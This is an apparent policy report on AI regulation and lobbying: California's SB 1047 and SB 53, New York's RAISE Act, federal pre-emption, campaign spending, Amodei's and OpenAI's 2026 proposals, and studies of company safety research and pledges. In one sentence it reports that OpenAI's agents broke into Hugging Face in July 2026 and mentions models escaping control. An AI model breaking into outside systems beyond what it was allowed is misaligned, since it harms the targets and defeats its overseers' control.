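SB 1047 lost some of its force before it reached Newsom. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators offering to support the bill if Wiener changed it. Anthropic asked him to remove the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned agency that would supervise frontier models. Wiener largely agreed to both in August. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain.

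OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Jason Kwon, its strategy chief, wrote that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta objected too. Meta publishes open models, which anyone can download and modify, and it feared being held responsible for what others did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticized the shutdown requirement for similar reasons. SB 53 contains neither the duty of care nor the shutdown requirement. A draft of SB 53 kept the audits, starting in 2030, but Wiener removed them late in the negotiations.

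In his veto message, Newsom instead objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet the bill he signed a year later has the same 10^26 threshold and exempts companies with modest revenue from most of its duties. His objection to covering only the largest models therefore explains little about which bills he would sign.

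He also asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites this alongside a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The paper argues that such demands can become circular, because companies hold much of the evidence and need not share it unless a law requires them to. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

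Casper and colleagues also examined a well-known article that urged a high standard of evidence for AI policy. Five of its 17 authors had not disclosed their positions at companies that regulation might affect. One was Li, co-founder of the start-up World Labs, whom Newsom had chosen to help lead an expert group on AI. The group's report shaped SB 53. Li's company gave her an interest in the outcome, but the report recommended whistleblower protection and outside assessment, which someone who only wanted to block regulation would probably not have supported.

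Safety groups had also lobbied. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to SB 1047, repeated a claim that the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's official sponsors, had "drafted the bill in all but name" after receiving nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. It also pointed out that hundreds of academics had called the bill unworkable, and that Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, both San Francisco-area Democrats, had opposed it. Some of these opponents had ties to industry, but many did not.

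The companies sought a weaker law and got one, which is good evidence of influence. But Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if the result is against the public interest, and people still disagree about whether SB 1047 would have made anyone safer.

### New York, Illinois and SB 813

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing it that December. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with language from SB 53.

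New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, giving companies 72 hours where California usually allows 15 days, and it is creating an office to oversee developers. Still, California's compromise had become the standard that companies asked other states to copy. A uniform rule saves them legal work, but it also applied the concessions they had won in California to New York.

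Illinois went further than both states with SB 315, which required outside audits. Anthropic supported SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An audit could address the weakness in SB 53, since someone outside the company would check whether it had followed its framework. The audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see, the same problems that METR and Apollo faced at OpenAI.

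Under California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers. An early version of the bill would have protected certified developers against some lawsuits over harm their models caused.

If a certified model helped a criminal shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sued, the developer would ordinarily have to defend the care it took. An early version of SB 813 would have let it answer that a licensed organisation had approved its precautions. This protection would encourage companies to submit to inspection voluntarily. But certifiers would compete for customers, so companies could choose a lenient one, as they can with paid auditors, unless the state policed the certifiers closely.

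### Federal pre-emption and the White House Accord

Companies that disliked state laws could also ask the federal government to override them, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei campaigned against the measure, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to put pre-emption into that year's defence bill also failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

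OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state rules in March 2025. Its *AI progress and recommendations* argued that AI at roughly the current level should face minimal extra regulation and no "50-state patchwork". Fifty conflicting laws would be a burden, particularly for small companies, but the 2025 proposals would have blocked state laws without putting a federal safety law in their place.

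On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed exactly two years earlier, would have made the external auditor compulsory. Under the Accord, a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise to the president.

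### Lobbying and campaign money

The newer AI companies quickly increased their spending on federal lobbying, according to disclosure forms. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million, while Meta spent more than $26 million. These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, including chips, copyright and government contracts, so nobody can tell from them how much was spent on safety laws.

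Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light national rules over state laws, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. That is about 20 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025. According to its filings, its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees.

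In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Public First Action does not have to name all its donors, so the record of its funding is less complete. In June Amodei wrote that Anthropic also intended to provide "substantial financial backing" for its proposed law on model testing. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that Leading the Future had disclosed no new donations for the quarter, which suggests that the balance of funding had shifted by then.

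Most of this money, including the money spent in support of regulation, comes from people and companies with a stake in AI.

### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounted approvingly. In August 2026 he compared a proposed body for testing models before release to a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in line while China caught up. His argument is Stigler's, and it should be tested regardless of his own interests as an investor.

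Rules protect large firms when compliance costs about the same for everyone. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.02% of its revenue, one with $500 million pays 2%, and one with $50 million pays 20%. Existing laws mostly spare companies of the smallest size. Under SB 53, a company with $50 million in revenue has to do little beyond basic disclosure and incident reporting, even if it trains an enormous model. Most start-ups and open models have no obligations. Training DeepSeek's V3, the open model from 2024, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold.

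The theory fits companies just above the revenue line better, because they have the same duties as Google. A fixed computing threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. SB 1047's cost test would have exempted that cheaper run. SB 53 has only the revenue test, which protects a successful newcomer less. But a $1 million fine and a requirement to publish documents are a weak barrier for a company that can afford such a run.

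The companies' behaviour in 2024 is a bigger problem for the theory. OpenAI led the market then and should have welcomed SB 1047 if it wanted rules to keep rivals out, but it fought the bill, as did Google and Meta. Anthropic, which was smaller, gave the bill lukewarm support after getting it weakened. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed it in the name of start-ups, had far more money than most of the bill's defenders.

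OpenAI's position changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models, and in the same month he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that strict standards should not apply to "technology far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had more to lose from delay, because strong competitors could use the time. These statements are consistent with OpenAI supporting regulation in general but opposing rules that would slow it down.

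Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, by saanyaojha, defends Amodei by noting that he made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. His warnings were the same then, and in 2023 he also asked the Senate for mandatory testing. But in 2024, when Anthropic was behind, it asked California to drop penalties that would apply before any harm occurred, and for the next two years it mainly backed transparency laws. In June 2026, with Anthropic among the leaders, Amodei wanted Trump's AI order to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

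Anthropic asked for tougher enforcement once it was ahead of its competitors, which people who believe in regulatory capture could cite as evidence. Amodei says Claude Mythos had proved that frontier models could endanger banks and infrastructure, so transparency was no longer enough. Both explanations could be true. Mythos did change many people's minds, including those of officials with no financial stake in Anthropic.

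### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On the day he announced a delay in Anthropic's own training, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a federal law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
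2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, possibly through a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait.
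5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days under the fourth principle. He wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single company could endanger the public by defecting.

Some of this would hurt Anthropic. Suppose it leads its closest rival by three months, and only a model that advances the frontier triggers the wait. Anthropic would spend 60 to 90 days unable to use its best model for capabilities research while the rival kept working, and could lose most of its lead. The fifth principle could help Anthropic, because a law that slows every company equally would leave it near the front.

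Mowshowitz quotes two further passages that count against the capture theory. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could still go further in most areas. He also writes that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. A company designing a law for its own benefit would probably have asked for pre-emption and a shield against lawsuits. The industry sought roughly this in 2025, and an early version of SB 813 offered part of it.

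The critics' best point is about who would run the system. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained in Freedom Bunker that Amodei says nothing about keeping the regulators honest, and that rules only companies with large legal teams can handle let those companies shut out newcomers. Exempting small developers only partly answers the second complaint, because any that want to reach the frontier must eventually pass the tests. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would have been useful in June 2026, when officials blocked Anthropic's models after a struggle inside the administration.

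Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, goes further and claims that the auditors would come from organisations that Anthropic, its investors or its founders' families control. The field is small and many people in it have personal ties, as Open Philanthropy's own disclosures show, but "control" is an exaggeration. METR refuses money from AI companies and publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in May. A law could require evaluators to disclose such ties, or have the government choose the evaluator for each company.

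Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but asked why the company winning the race should decide its rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wanted regulation that did not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their objection does not depend on Amodei being insincere, since even a sincere executive can overlook a remedy that would ruin his company.

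Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered Amodei by promoting one such remedy, a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. Amodei's objections to a pause also apply to a ban. He may be right, but a ban would destroy most of Anthropic's value, so others have reason to check his arguments especially carefully.

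A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their second principle was that progress past successive thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Both essays support thresholds, but Amodei asked for a law and a government that could enforce it, while Altman and Brockman wrote about standards that developers would share.

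OpenAI proposed setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is eight, and a better model has a lower number. Unlike a revenue test, this would cover a cheap model from a small company if the model was good enough. It also needs careful rules, because two companies' scores are comparable only if they test on the same text and count words in the same way. The educational technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal amounted to no limits. That is harsh, but a limit that can rise over time restrains a company only if someone else decides when to raise it.

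OpenAI openly described one commercial reason for wanting common rules. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, the company said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards. Any company that restrains itself would like its competitors to do the same. This motive differs from the one in Stigler's theory because the rule would extend to rivals a burden the company already bears, and need not keep anyone out. Brockman signed this essay after paying for a campaign against state AI laws. These actions are consistent only if he wants limits set by Washington or by the industry itself.

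Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate leaders had promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation Congress passed. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

Amodei also endorsed three bills that would tighten controls on exports of AI technology, including advanced chips. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, lawmakers were negotiating to add them to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of 2026. That made them the part of his programme closest to becoming law. For years Amodei has made serious security arguments for these controls, but the controls would also hold back DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, whose free models compete with Anthropic's paid ones.

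## Measurements across companies and the research literature

Most of what outsiders know about commercial pressure on AI safety comes from public episodes such as resignations, leaks and lawsuits. A company without such episodes may be better run or just more secretive. Some researchers have therefore counted papers, citations, kept promises and staff across many companies, including those that never had a scandal. However, they can count only what somebody has published.

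### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords and an OpenAI language model to pick out 1,178 on safety or reliability, which they sorted by topic. They split the credit for papers with authors from several institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half the citations.

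| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Share of papers on safety or reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Share of papers on high-risk uses and harms | 6% | 4% |

The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and about testing models before release. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

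The last row covers subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these areas, but their figures support a milder claim, because universities neglected them nearly as much. Papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour made up about 0.4% of each group's output.

Universities wrote about misinformation in 1.5% of their papers and companies in 0.5%, and the gap for medicine was similar. But companies wrote more often about false statements and coding errors, which paying customers notice. These topics appeared in 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews with ethics staff showed the same pattern.

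The counts are rough because a keyword search can miss papers that use different terms for a subject. The data also omit OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters, so one paper can greatly change a company's position.

The study also omits research that companies don't publish, so a company that studies a danger and hides the results looks the same in its data as one that never studied it. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding work back for competitive reasons.

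### Why company papers get more citations

The citation lead is not a reliable measure of how far companies set the research agenda, because researchers also cite a paper when they have used something that came with it. Suppose a company releases a model, and 1,000 academics test it for bias and cite the paper that introduced it. The company gains 1,000 citations even if all of them think its approach to bias is wrong.

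Companies can also run experiments that others can't. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how universities struggle to examine or reproduce results from models whose workings are secret. If only three companies can study how the largest models change during training, anyone writing about the subject has to cite them.

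Strauss and colleagues found that choice of topic did not explain company papers' lead in citations. After they controlled for topic, a company paper still had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with under 2% for a university paper. Access remains a possible explanation. A better test would compare papers that come with a model, dataset or tool with papers that only make an argument.

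A company can also influence outside research without persuading or paying anyone, because it partly decides what outsiders can find out when it chooses which models they may examine.

### Papers that technology companies funded

For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for funders. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

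In one study, industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations. Papers with public or charitable funding had a median of 44, and papers that named no funder had a median of 10.

Its headline result is less reliable. The paper reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 50, for instance, if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each.

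This calculation favours small groups. If one paper in ten gets at least 10 citations and one in a hundred gets at least 100, a group of 100 papers has an h-index of 10, which is 10% of its papers. A group of 10,000 has an h-index of 100, which is only 1%. The larger group looks ten times worse, although its papers are cited at the same rates. The real data included about five times as many papers with public or charitable funding as with industry funding.

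The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and says that funding therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives under 2%.

Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers cited one another more than expected, a tendency they call insularity, but the other two groups of papers were even more insular. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years against 5.03 for unfunded papers.

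The study covers AI research in general, so it can't show how company money affected safety research. It also stops in 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It relies on authors to name their funders, and some forget or choose not to.

### The comparison with tobacco

In a 2021 paper, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries used research money to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions and scientists' research questions, and to find sympathetic academics. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

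*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how funding can distort a field even when every researcher is honest. Suppose ten scientists study whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier. Five suspect that they do and five doubt it, and a company funds only the doubters. The money lets them run larger studies, so they publish more, win better jobs and train more students. After ten years, most of the published research finds little harm.

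Companies can also choose a study design that suits them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a study in which Twitter staff measured whether fact-checking notes reduced the spread of false posts. The staff counted only the shares made after a note appeared, by which time most of the sharing was over. The notes reduced sharing by that measure but did much less to limit a post's total spread.

The example from Meta is more debatable. In a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time. A collaboration on the 2020 election used a stricter test and dismissed a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. That result would have passed the looser test. But the stricter test is good practice when researchers check many outcomes at once, so the fault may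 lie mainly with the well-being study.

The comparison with tobacco has weaknesses. Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies say publicly that theirs could be catastrophic. The companies in Strauss and colleagues' data also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did. AI has large benefits that cigarettes lacked, and companies can give academics computing power that a university could not afford. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples, mostly from social media, and do not measure how common these practices are in AI safety.

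A critic can answer that companies may publicise one danger to distract from another. Coca-Cola, for example, funded research on how a lack of exercise causes obesity. Strauss and colleagues come close to saying this about AI when they argue that commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk have both drawn companies towards "speculative future dangers" and away from harms to present users. Their argument was easier to make in early 2025 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies may still be neglecting present users, but the work on models that escape control was not just a distraction.

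The comparison with cigarette makers is too favorable to technology companies in one respect. Scientists could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, but many of the records that would show how chatbots affect people belong to the companies that sell the chatbots.

### Audits of companies' promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on subjects such as testing, security and research into social harm. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on these commitments using 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024.

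The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Every company got the point for reporting what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, though some of those may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

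One question was whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, earned the point; OpenAI and Anthropic did not. To earn it, a company had to identify such a team and publish something showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The results are useful evidence of what companies were willing to put in writing, but they don't show whether the teams at Google or Anthropic could stop a launch.

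Wang and colleagues admit that the commitments were often too vague to score. Two of them scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, compared with about 50% expected from coin tosses. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The researchers also can't tell whether the commitments changed anything, because they have no scores from before companies made the commitments.

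The promises from the 2024 summit in Seoul were more definite. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, set limits on severe risks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay within those limits. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted 12 companies with a framework by May 2025. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

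In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field, but they also found the commitments so vague that readers often could not tell whether a company had kept them. Because they scored only the documents, a company with careful engineers but a poor framework would still have done badly.

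The later conditions about competitors fit badly with the Seoul text, which has no exception for a company whose rival has gone ahead.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' conduct more broadly. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and readiness for existential risk. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

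The July 2025 scores in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A score of 4.0 is an A.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |

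Six of the seven scores rose, but the same report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios based the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) on that finding. Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 even though it gave up the central promise of its safety policy that year. A promise to pause is a small part of one of the six areas scored, and a company can offset its loss by publishing more elsewhere. The institute also changed some indicators and added a reviewer between editions, so small changes in score mean little.

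Averaging can hide a serious failure. A company with an A in five areas and an F in existential safety would get 3.33 overall, a B+. No company came close to those grades, but existential safety was the weakest area, and no company scored above a D+ in it.

The index has drawn reasonable complaints, several from inside the project. One reviewer called the section on current harms "not a fully representative assessment". The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

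The institute is also a campaigning organisation, and two of the 37 indicators reflect that. A company scores higher on one by answering the institute's survey, and on the other by endorsing a 2025 statement supporting a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company could take safety seriously and still reject that ban.

The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them is Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't check whether she graded OpenAI or what grade she gave. OpenAI still came second, so any effect on its result was probably small.

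The index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies whose commercial incentives may favour profit over safety. It may have some effect on the leaders, which answer its survey. It seems to have had little effect on xAI, which in 2026 failed to answer for the first time and then received an F.

### Counting people and money

Nobody has good figures for how many people work on AI safety or how much they spend. The available figures are partial, come from different years and use different definitions. Google DeepMind gave the growth rates of its alignment and testing group, 39% and then 37%, but not its size. The figure of $400 million a year for the whole field is an informal estimate. If it is roughly right, the field spends in a year what Anthropic alone took in about every three days in the first nine months of 2026.

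Definitions can greatly change a headcount. Of the nearly 350 people Microsoft counted in responsible AI in 2023, about 120 worked on it full time. If the other 230 each gave it half a day a week, they added the equivalent of 23 full-time staff. Microsoft could then accurately report either nearly 350 people or about 143 full-time equivalents.

Growth figures need a comparison too. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of them safety staff, and the number of safety staff grows at Google DeepMind's two rates while the company triples in size and launches products four times as often.

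| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Safety staff | 50 | 95 |
| Safety staff as a share of the total | 5% | 3.2% |
| Launches a year | 10 | 40 |
| Safety staff per launch | 5 | 2.4 |

The company has nearly doubled its safety staff, but their share of its workforce has fallen by more than a third. For basic research, the absolute number is the better guide, because a new method for detecting deception is equally useful however many salespeople the company hires. The share matters more for reviews and monitoring, since that work grows with the number of products, and staffing has not kept up.

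The industry-wide share can also fall while every company raises its own. Suppose the only AI company has 2,000 employees and increases its safety team from 100 to 120, from 5% of its staff to 6%. If new competitors then appear with 8,000 employees, 80 of them in safety, the industry has twice as many safety staff as before, but their share has dropped from 5% to 2%.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found more safety tests, company policies and government institutes, but concluded that they were not keeping pace with the use of AI.

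No leading AI company is known to regularly publish the size of its safety staff, their budget or their share of its computing power. OpenAI gave a rare public figure when it promised its Superalignment team a 20% share, but outsiders could not check it. Companies also rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights. According to Strauss and colleagues, the same is true of records of how people use the models, reports of safety failures, and the results of internal tests that never appear in a paper.

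OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute's survey that its Foundation would invest at least $1 billion of its $25 billion pledge in the year starting in March 2026. It did not say how much of either sum was for AI resilience and how much was for health.
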